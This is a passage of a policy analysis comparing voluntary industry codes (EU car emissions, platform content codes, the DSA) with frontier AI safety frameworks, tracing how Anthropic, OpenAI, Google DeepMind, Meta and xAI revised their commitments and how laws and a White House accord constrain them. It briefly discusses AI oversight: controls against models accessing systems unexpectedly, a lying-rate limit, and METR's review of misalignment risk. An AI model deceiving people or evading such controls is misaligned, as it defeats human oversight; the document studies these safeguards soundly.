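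The first fine under the DSA was based on duties in the act itself, not on a code. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches: its paid blue checkmark deceived users, its library of adverts was not transparent or reliable enough, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its obligations on transparency and researchers' access, and gave it six months to carry out the plan (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026).

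The case shows that a code and a law can differ in practice even when they cover the same measures. The 2018 disinformation code and the DSA both cover advert libraries and data for researchers. Twitter was able to leave the code in 2023 without any direct penalty, but it remained bound by the DSA.

### Did the codes produce the laws?

The EU's goal of 120 grams was older than the carmakers' agreement, so the agreement did not give the EU the idea of regulating emissions. The Commission announced a law in February 2007, almost two years before ACEA's deadline for meeting its target. According to the text of the car regulation, published by the Council of the European Union, the Commission's review had found progress towards 140 grams. But the EU wanted 120, and the voluntary agreement was never going to deliver that.

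The agreement did make the law easier to write. Officials already had a unit of measurement, a laboratory test and several years of data. AirClim's *Slow pace of car CO2 cuts* notes that the Commission kept using reports designed for the voluntary target to check compliance with the legal limits. The monitoring could not show how far each manufacturer was from its own limit, but the data was published regularly and made the slow progress after 2000 hard to deny.

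The agreement may also have delayed the law. The EU originally wanted new cars to average 120 grams by 2005, but they still averaged 145.7 grams in 2009. If the Commission would otherwise have legislated in 1998, a decade of voluntary progress was a poor substitute. But governments with large car industries might have blocked a law then, in which case the agreement brought some cuts that Europe would not otherwise have had. Nobody can tell from the emissions figures which would have happened, and the case for weak first steps depends heavily on the answer.

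For platforms, the codes and the law influenced each other. In 2020 Wahl reported that the results of the hate speech monitoring would feed into the planned DSA, and that the Commission was considering ways to make all platforms set up effective systems for handling reports. The Commission published its critical assessment of the disinformation code that September and proposed the DSA in December. Both codes had given officials practice in asking platforms for information and a record of what the companies would not do voluntarily.

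But scandals and elections had created much of the demand for regulation. By 2020, people had worried for years about foreign interference in elections, and the pandemic had brought many false health claims. Germany had already passed its own law, and a single European law appealed to governments and companies that did not want 27 different ones. The EU would quite possibly have regulated platforms without either code, although the law might have been vaguer and lawmakers less well informed.

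The law then influenced the code in turn. The signatories wrote the 2022 disinformation code so that it could be recognised under the DSA, and much of the tightening came about because that law was already on its way. The Commission's demands explain the change from the 2018 code better than anything the signatories had learned, although an incrementalist who looked only at the text would see a weak code maturing into a strong one.

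Both cases had a public record of what the industry had failed to do and, unlike the American advertisers' code, a legislature willing to act.

### The free-expression objection

Critics of the platform codes object that officials can bypass legislation and the courts by pressing companies to delete posts "voluntarily". A government normally needs a law to ban a kind of speech, and a person it accuses can go to court. Under this arrangement, the company decides what is illegal, often by applying its own terms of service, and the author may never get a court hearing. A company that fears regulation also tends to delete too much, because officials criticise it for what it leaves online and seldom for what it takes down.

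The monitoring of the hate speech code encouraged this bias. Civil society groups reported posts they believed to be illegal, and the Commission published the share that companies removed. A company that deleted every reported post would have scored 100 percent. Some of these posts may well have been lawful, since Facebook disagreed with 15.5 percent of the reports in 2022 and Instagram with 16.4 percent. The Commission wrote in 2019 that a removal rate of about 70 percent was satisfactory, because the line between hate speech and protected speech "is not always easy to draw".

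There is some evidence of wrongful removals. Between January and March 2019, Facebook received 1.1 million appeals over posts it had treated as hate speech, and it restored 130,000 of the posts. That is about 12 percent of the appeals and about 3 percent of the 4 million posts it removed as hate speech that quarter. The true error rate could be higher because many people do not appeal. These totals are for the whole company rather than the EU, so they are little help in estimating how many errors the code caused.

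The European Commission replies that national laws define which content is illegal, and that the DSA protects users from excessive removal. Platforms must explain their decisions, and appeals have already restored millions of pieces of content. This is a good answer to the complaint about informal pressure. On this point, critics of government pressure should prefer the DSA to the 2016 code, because elected legislators adopted the DSA and it gives people rights that the code did not.

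Independent appeals also show that platforms both leave up content they should remove and remove content they should leave up. The DSA lets users take disputes to certified bodies outside the company, and one of these, Appeals Centre Europe, has received more than 30,000 disputes. Euronews (2026) reports that the centre overturned 83 percent of TikTok's decisions to leave up potential hate speech, and 58 percent of YouTube's. These rates are much higher than the companies' overall error rates, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. The centre also found that Facebook had wrongly removed a Czech photographer's pictures under its nudity rules.

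The Commission's reply works less well for the disinformation code, because most false statements are legal. The code's defenders can point out that much of it concerns adverts, fake accounts, labels and access to data, and that adding a fact-check to a post is different from deleting it. Democracy Reporting International argues that enforcing the EU's rules would make platforms more transparent and better protect everyone's freedom of speech. But a platform can show a post to fewer people after a fact-checker has rated it false, and the person who posted it may not know.

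The dispute has also become diplomatic. The American administration that took office in January 2025 condemned the EU's content rules within weeks, according to the Daily Tribune (2025). Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) said the fine would probably raise tensions with the White House. The EU fined X for deceptive design and lack of transparency, not for failing to delete posts.

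The Commission could answer part of the objection by changing its tests of the hate speech code so that monitors also report lawful but offensive posts and publish how many of those the companies removed. A company would then score worse for deleting too much as well as too little.

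## How frontier AI frameworks changed between 2023 and 2026

AI developers have mostly decided for themselves when to revise their frameworks and what to change, whereas the European Commission told online platforms what their disinformation code lacked and asked them for a stronger one. Anthropic has revised its framework most often, issuing nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and has also published its own assessment of how well the policy worked.

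### Four hopes for the 2023 policy

Anthropic expected its policy to reduce risk in four ways. The table lists them and shows how Anthropic judged the results in February 2026.

| Mechanism | What Anthropic hoped for | Its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Internal pressure | Staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and so build them faster | It worked, most clearly for filters that block help with weapons |
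| Imitation by rivals | Other developers would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or shape laws | It worked: OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed, and some governments now require frameworks |
| Consensus at thresholds | When a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act | It mostly failed, because tests could not show clearly whether a model had reached one |
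| Government coordination | By the time the hardest safeguards fell due, governments would help to put them in place | It has not happened, and American policy has turned towards competitiveness |

Anthropic overstates a little how much other developers have imitated it. Most of the twelve developers with frameworks published them after an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where companies had promised governments they would. Still, rivals probably did copy some practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes one way this happens. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices.

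The failure to build consensus did more damage, because an if-then commitment is of little use if nobody can agree that its condition has been met. Once Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests does not show that a novice could use a model to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company applied stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it had a weak case for asking others to do the same because it was uncertain about the risk itself.

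### From version 1.0 to version 3.4

The table lists the main changes to the policy. It draws on Anthropic's changelog and, for version 3.0, on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI.

| Version | Added or strengthened | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards; more outside advice | Tests every six months instead of three; less specific test methods and safeguards |
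| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes; more detail on AI research | The promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the present one |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | Protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports; a public roadmap of safety goals; outside review in some cases | The general promise to pause; the strongest security standard, now only a recommendation to the industry |
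| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A duty to disclose each redaction in a public risk report | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance |

Before issuing version 2.0, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed version 1.0. It reported that it had completed its latest tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that one group of tests was not designed to establish the required safety margin of a sixfold increase in scale. It began tracking the missing techniques. But it responded to the late tests by doubling the interval between tests, and it replaced the fixed margin with a looser requirement to make informal estimates.

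Both decisions had a sensible rationale, since rushing made the tests worse and nobody could reliably predict the margin. The three-day delay was also trivial. But it shows that a company that writes its own rules and checks its own compliance can end a breach by relaxing the requirement.

The change in version 2.1 matters more for the incrementalist claim. Anthropic's first policy left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it by the time the company's models reached ASL-3. Anthropic dropped this kind of promise in March 2025, two months before it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in tidy levels, and promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. Version 3.0 later removed the need to define them.

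Since then, Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten the threshold for AI that automates AI research. The threshold now applies if AI progress doubles in speed, or if Anthropic expects it to, and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally achieve a ninefold gain in a year, by combining three times the computing power with algorithms that are three times as efficient, they would need an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Version 3.4 clarifies that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic argues that the threshold should identify a runaway acceleration. This reading also makes the threshold harder to reach, and many of the policy's remaining strict requirements apply only to models that have crossed it.

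Version 3.4 was still the latest when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. The next addition may be a framework on how fast AI development should proceed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap called for one.

### How version 3.0 replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed this language and separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

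The difference is clearest at the threshold for automated research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with a model that crosses it make a strong argument that nobody, including a leading state, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights. At the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of its AI development, test its models and safeguards, and publish what it finds. The company can complete all of these demanding tasks without reaching the level of safety it recommends.

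Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match a model past the research threshold, it will delay until it can show that it has contained the risk or until it loses its lead. If all the rivals with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers the case in which other developers press ahead without strong safeguards, which Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for.

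The old promise had exceptions too. Williams and Freund trace them to version 1.0, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless and clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened this to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. The commitment was therefore already conditional in principle, but Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards that it might raise if other developers are careful, instead of strict ones that it might lower if they are not.

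### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing is a collective action problem, because the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If one pauses while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

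Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the old requirements. RAND describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the model weights from state-backed attackers by then without a pause that might last years, or restrictions with much the same effect.

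Karnofsky describes how the old requirements affected work inside Anthropic, which regards the internal pressure they created as the policy's main success. Staff had worked urgently towards ASL-3, which was difficult but achievable. ASL-4 seemed so daunting that they could either gamble on measures unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon. The requirement also distorted the company's judgment of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a very costly delay, so the people assessing the model had a reason to conclude that it had not.

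That problem could affect any code in which a firm both measures the danger and pays for the response. One solution is to make it less burdensome to admit danger, as Anthropic did, and the other is to have somebody else measure it. Version 3.0 does a little of the second by requiring an outside review when a report covers a model past the research threshold and Anthropic has redacted important information. When Anthropic defends a decision mainly by comparing itself with competitors, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

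### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Many critics thought the new policy was reasonable but objected to how Anthropic had presented the old one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, which makes it harder to trust and makes it harder for developers and governments to coordinate. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger, who helped draft the first version, had dismissed a critic who thought the conditions for a pause were unclear, replying that they were "very clear" and appeared in bold on the second page.

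Hubinger later said in his defence that he had only stated where the lines were, not that the company would never move them. The policy had always allowed revisions, but a reader of the original sentence would have had trouble guessing how much the company thought it could change. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also that the company should answer for having made the promise. That seems fair. Anthropic gained trust from a commitment whose hardest part lay in the future, much as companies do with net-zero pledges, and it changed the terms before that part came due. By announcing the change early, it was more honest than the companies that quietly stopped reporting on their climate targets, but it also gave outsiders good reason to trust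 the next such promise less.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that the company would have evaded by arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small. They also point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. But they think a pause would have been a credible warning, while a report in which the company admits unacceptable risk and defends a release anyway will get much less attention. They worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without adding the risk reports. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as spending a minimum amount on its safety goals.

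### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI had put a similar exception in its policy ten months earlier. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable protection. OpenAI listed this change in its changelog. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of framework revisions, reports other changes that the changelog omitted. One turned a promise to keep enabling research and testing by outsiders and governments into a discretionary clause. Another added a footnote saying that smaller or adjusted copies of a model below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures.

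Google DeepMind's version 3.0, also from 2025, lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. Each of these clauses is defensible by itself, since a safeguard does less good if people can get the same help from another company's model. Together they can weaken safeguards across the industry. Suppose three developers block 95, 90 and 60 percent of dangerous requests. If each may lower its safeguards to match its weakest rival's, all three can end up at 60 percent, even though two of them would have preferred to block more. The research group SaferAI warns of this kind of collective weakening in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

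Another clause in Anthropic's version 3.0 works in the opposite direction. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but only if it can do so at similar cost. In the example, that could raise everyone to 95 percent. However, Anthropic need not delay a release while it catches up.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Zhu's comparisons show what else changed at the other large developers.

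- **Google DeepMind** had a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 dropped the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. It also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.1, in 2026, went the other way and strengthened more commitments than it weakened.
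- **Meta** had promised not to release a model that crossed its "high" risk threshold. Its 2026 version allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level and there is strong evidence that they withstand attack. The revision also contained 57 new commitments, more than any other in the study. In March 2025 Meta had replaced its earlier framework with an altered file under the same version number, which no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable ones.
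- **xAI** set a limit for dishonesty in 2025: a model had to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK. In June 2026 it replaced this with a general statement that it would judge whether each risk was acceptable. The old limit was very lax, but outsiders could at least check it. xAI has never published an account of what it changed between versions.

Microsoft made a smaller change that may become common. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in 2026 it changed this to every twelve, to "align with regulatory obligations". The new interval matches the minimum in the EU's code for AI models, which requires a review at least once a year.

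### Zhu's count of the revisions

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected all 43 public versions of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with anything each company had published about its revisions. Seven developers had issued more than one version, and Zhu traced commitments through twelve of their 19 revisions. Zhu treated anything from "we must" to "we may" as a commitment, and counted a change only if it affected what the company had to do, such as who must act, when, how firmly or with what consequence.

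The companies changed 306 existing commitments, and 230 of those changes (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments, which that percentage excludes. The table adds up Zhu's figures for each company and counts the additions as tightening.

| Developer (revisions traced) | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Share strengthened or added |
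|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2) | 103 | 14 | 48 | 38 percent |
| OpenAI (1) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 29 percent |
| Google DeepMind (2) | 23 | 17 | 19 | 61 percent |
| Meta (1) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 86 percent |
| Microsoft (1) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 57 percent |
| Naver (1) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 54 percent |
| xAI (4) | 43 | 23 | 22 | 51 percent |
| Total | 230 | 77 | 173 | 52 percent |

(The total of 306 implies 76 strengthened commitments, one fewer than the detailed figures.)

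By this count the frameworks tightened about as much as they loosened, but the result depends on which companies and commitments are included. Without Meta, the share that tightened falls to 45 percent. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it had become stricter in one respect and looser in another. Leaving out those 54 mixed cases raises the share that tightened to 58 percent.

### Which count is fairer?

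The 75 percent figure is biased because it counts dropped commitments against a company but does not count new ones in its favour. A developer that replaced one rule with a better rule on a different subject would appear only to have weakened its framework. Including additions fixes this but treats all commitments as equally valuable, so a promise that the company "may consider" something offsets the loss of a promise to stop training.

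Comparing only the commitments that survived in some form, which Zhu's figures allow, avoids both problems. In the eight revisions for which the company published an account of its changes, 148 surviving commitments got weaker and 54 got stronger, so weakening made up 73 percent of the changes. Removals therefore explain very little of the original result.

The 75 percent figure is the better guide to whether a company will keep a promise in its present form, and it is discouraging. The count with additions is a fairer measure of how much the frameworks demand in total, though weighting the commitments by importance would improve it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy suggests that weighting might make the frameworks look weaker, since it added mostly reports and goals and its losses include the promise to pause. That resembles the hollowing and fortifying in Canadian mining, where the association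 relaxed expensive rules and strengthened cheap ones.

The totals also depend on which revisions Zhu counted. Zhu left out seven, six of them Anthropic's, so the totals exclude both the promise Anthropic dropped in version 2.1 and the powers it gave its trust in version 3.2.

### What companies disclosed about their changes

Zhu then asked whether readers would learn of each change from the company's own account of the revision. Across the eight revisions that had such an account, the companies clearly identified 140 of 392 changes, or 36 percent. For another 34 percent, they mentioned the general subject without saying what had changed or in which direction. They did not mention the remaining 30 percent.

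Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. They clearly identified 30 percent of the changes that loosened a commitment and 48 percent of those that strengthened one. If vague mentions also count as disclosure, the figures are 67 and 70 percent. The gap therefore comes mostly from companies describing loosened commitments more vaguely, rather than omitting them more often. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may simply be proudest of what they added.

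Anthropic often publishes a marked-up copy of its framework that shows every edit, but it did not do so for version 3.0, its largest revision. The company published a long explanation of that version but did not mention, for example, that it had stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

The study first used a Claude model to classify 710 commitments, and the same model repeated the classification three times. Zhu checked 244 of the original classifications individually and later re-examined 249 on which the runs disagreed. Two other Claude models classified a sample of 50. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had become stricter or looser, but their agreement on whether the company had disclosed the change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Zhu wrote the rules that all the models followed, and no second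 person classified any commitments independently.

The results do not suggest that the models favoured Anthropic, which makes Claude, since Anthropic has one of the worst records in the table. The finding that existing commitments mostly weakened looks fairly solid because it holds when any one company is left out, with the share that weakened ranging from 67 to 78 percent. The finding on disclosure still needs to be confirmed by human readers.

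### How much the frameworks demand

SaferAI measured twelve of the frameworks against established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored them on 65 weighted criteria, including whether a company defines how much risk it will accept and who can stop a release. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. These scores date from 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its framework.

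A low score is unsurprising in a young industry, and nuclear power had decades to develop the practices that SaferAI looked for. The researchers therefore calculated a more realistic maximum score. A developer that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

The gap is widest for governance, where the combined best practices would score 75 percent and the median company scores 20 percent. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior official responsible for risk, and seven companies said nothing useful about internal audits. These are ordinary management arrangements that require no scientific advance, so if imitation worked as well as Anthropic hoped, the other companies should have copied them first.

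The ceiling may be somewhat too high, because practices from different companies may be incompatible and a company may have good reasons to prefer its own approach. SaferAI also scored what each framework contains, not whether the company follows it, so a developer's safety record could be better or worse than its score implies.

### What companies did

The most systematic evidence on compliance concerns an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Sixteen companies eventually signed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company on the evidence it had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for model weight security was only 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

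A company that scored zero for protecting its model weights may have had good security and published nothing about it, but the public could not tell. The commitments had no agreed form of reporting, so the companies that explained their practices best had an advantage over others that may have done just as much.

The safeguards Anthropic introduced in May 2025 are the best evidence that a framework can change what a company does. The ASL-3 standard in its framework required protection against people with modest resources who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. It also limited how fast data could leave its network, which makes a model's weights harder to steal because the files are very large.

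Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without the policy or something very much like it. The classifiers had to work in every product and on the platforms of partners that sell access to the models. Engineers had to keep them fast and cheap, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal and an official who could insist on it. Although Karnofsky is not a neutral observer, he is unsure whether the classifiers deserved so much effort, and he worries that the focus on model weights drew attention away from more routine security work.

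The wording of Anthropic's policy had become looser by then. Version 2.0 had made the ASL-3 standard less specific, and version 2.2, issued in the same month as the safeguards, removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers they had to stop. Yet the company's conduct became much stricter because it now had to keep an earlier promise. A count of textual changes like Zhu's does not capture this. The designers of if-then commitments had predicted this effect, and Anthropic kept the promise even though it was unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold.

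This is weaker support for the incrementalist claim than it might seem. Anthropic says it could manage these safeguards, and it rewrote the policy before it reached the ones it thought it could not manage. It is also a single company, founded by people unusually worried about AI. Anthropic reports that some other developers have introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons, but nobody has compared those developers with ones that had no framework.

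The looser policy has also produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October 2026 the company met one of its nonbinding goals almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters and comparing it with the outside testers it pays for the same work. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself. It has also kept to its schedule for risk reports, publishing one in February and another, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in August.

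Anthropic's most striking step came in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause did not depend on the text of its policy, which had not changed since July. The policy's only general provision on pausing, clarified in version 3.1, was that the company remained free to pause if it wanted to.

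## Whether AI has the conditions under which earlier codes tightened

Anthropic paused its releases in November 2026 because of something other than the text of its framework. Codes in earlier industries also tightened mainly because of outside pressure. They worked best where legislation was a credible threat, outsiders checked compliance, breaking a promise brought heavy penalties, one firm's failures hurt the others, and firms did not control revisions alone. By December 2026, AI developers faced a serious threat of legislation and a good deal of outside scrutiny, but most penalties were small and developers still wrote most of their own rules.

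### The threat of law

A strict federal law became more likely in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill for the new session. But the president can veto it, and the Trump administration prefers agreements. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that when the administration presented an accord with developers in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In the preemption model, firms offer just enough restraint to prevent a law. If many legislators support a bill but the president may never sign it, firms should therefore make visible concessions, but not very burdensome ones.

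The administration has also restricted models without waiting for Congress. In June 2026, Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The same day, OpenAI announced that only customers the administration had approved could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

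Of the earlier industries, only nuclear power faced a government that could stop it so abruptly. But in AI, officials were worried about hacking and decided case by case, so a developer could protect itself by staying on good terms with them as well as by making its models safer, and a stricter framework was not an obvious defence.

### What the laws require of a framework

States have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois follow at the start of 2027. In Europe, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The table draws on the texts of SB 53 and the EU code, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

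| Rule | What large developers must do | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
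| EU code of practice | Write a framework that covers four named risks; report on each model to the EU's AI Office | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

The American laws mainly require developers to publish their own frameworks and follow them. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of models used inside the company. It leaves developers to decide where to set the thresholds and how well the safeguards must work. A company can therefore comply by promising little and doing it, but it breaks the law if it promises more than it does.

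This gives developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate document, its "frontier compliance framework". Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained in October 2026 that this framework was weaker than the company's main policy and contained nothing binding about models used internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, records the complaint and the reply by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said the company needed flexibility. That is a fair point, because a company that risked a fine for every ambitious commitment would soon stop making them. But as a result, California enforces the looser of the two documents.

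The EU code comes closer to a minimum standard. It requires every signatory to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must define levels of risk in advance and may go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable, but they decide for themselves what is acceptable. A developer can also decline to sign, as Meta did, though the AI Act still applies to it.

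### Should a federal law override the states?

In American law, "preemption" means that a federal law displaces state laws, which is different from an industry using a code to prevent a law from being passed. In 2025 opponents of state regulation tried to block it without replacing it with a federal law. Parekh recounts that President Trump later signed an order to curtail state AI laws, and that Republican and Democratic states continued to regulate AI anyway.

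The effect of a federal law would depend largely on whether it set a floor or a ceiling for state rules. If Congress required only that developers publish a framework, a floor would extend California's basic rule to the whole country and leave Illinois's audits in place, while a ceiling would cancel the audits. Differences between state laws are a practical reason for a single rule, but that reason is stronger when the laws contradict each other than when some are just stricter. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, for example, and can satisfy both laws by reporting within 72 hours.

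Anthropic's own position has been unclear. In the autumn of 2026, someone leaked a draft bill that the company had shared with Congress. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thought it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. Calvin said it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. At the end of November he wrote that any federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

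Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He would accept a single federal rule on matters such as deepfakes and child safety, but wants states to remain free to respond to the most advanced models as they see fit. If Congress imposed a weak ceiling, the incrementalist claim would be much weaker, because a modest first rule would prevent stricter ones.

### The White House accord

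On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It contained four commitments and no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

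- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

The controls are meant, among other things, to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

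Supporters can point out that the companies went from undated promises to deadlines in nine weeks, and that they should have auditors a year before Illinois requires any audit. Responsible Care took 16 years to make outside certification compulsory. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord encouraging for an industry that has largely evaluated its own technology.

But Desai, whose company sells audits of this kind, also points out that the accord does not define who may carry one out, what makes an auditor independent or how to deal with conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a demanding auditor and another the firm that designed its controls, and both would keep the promise. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that developers can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation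 work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

Companies must also hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Each company could still give its auditor good criteria later. But if the standards describe only procedures, the audits may turn out like Responsible Care's, where certifiers checked management systems and emissions did not measurably fall.

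### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun letting outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the same access as employees. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares this to bank supervision, in which examiners work on site. Evaluators who see daily work are more likely to notice where people depart from written procedures, which INPO's inspectors looked for by watching crews.

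METR's recent work shows what such access can achieve. The nonprofit reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). METR also examined the company's August risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment.

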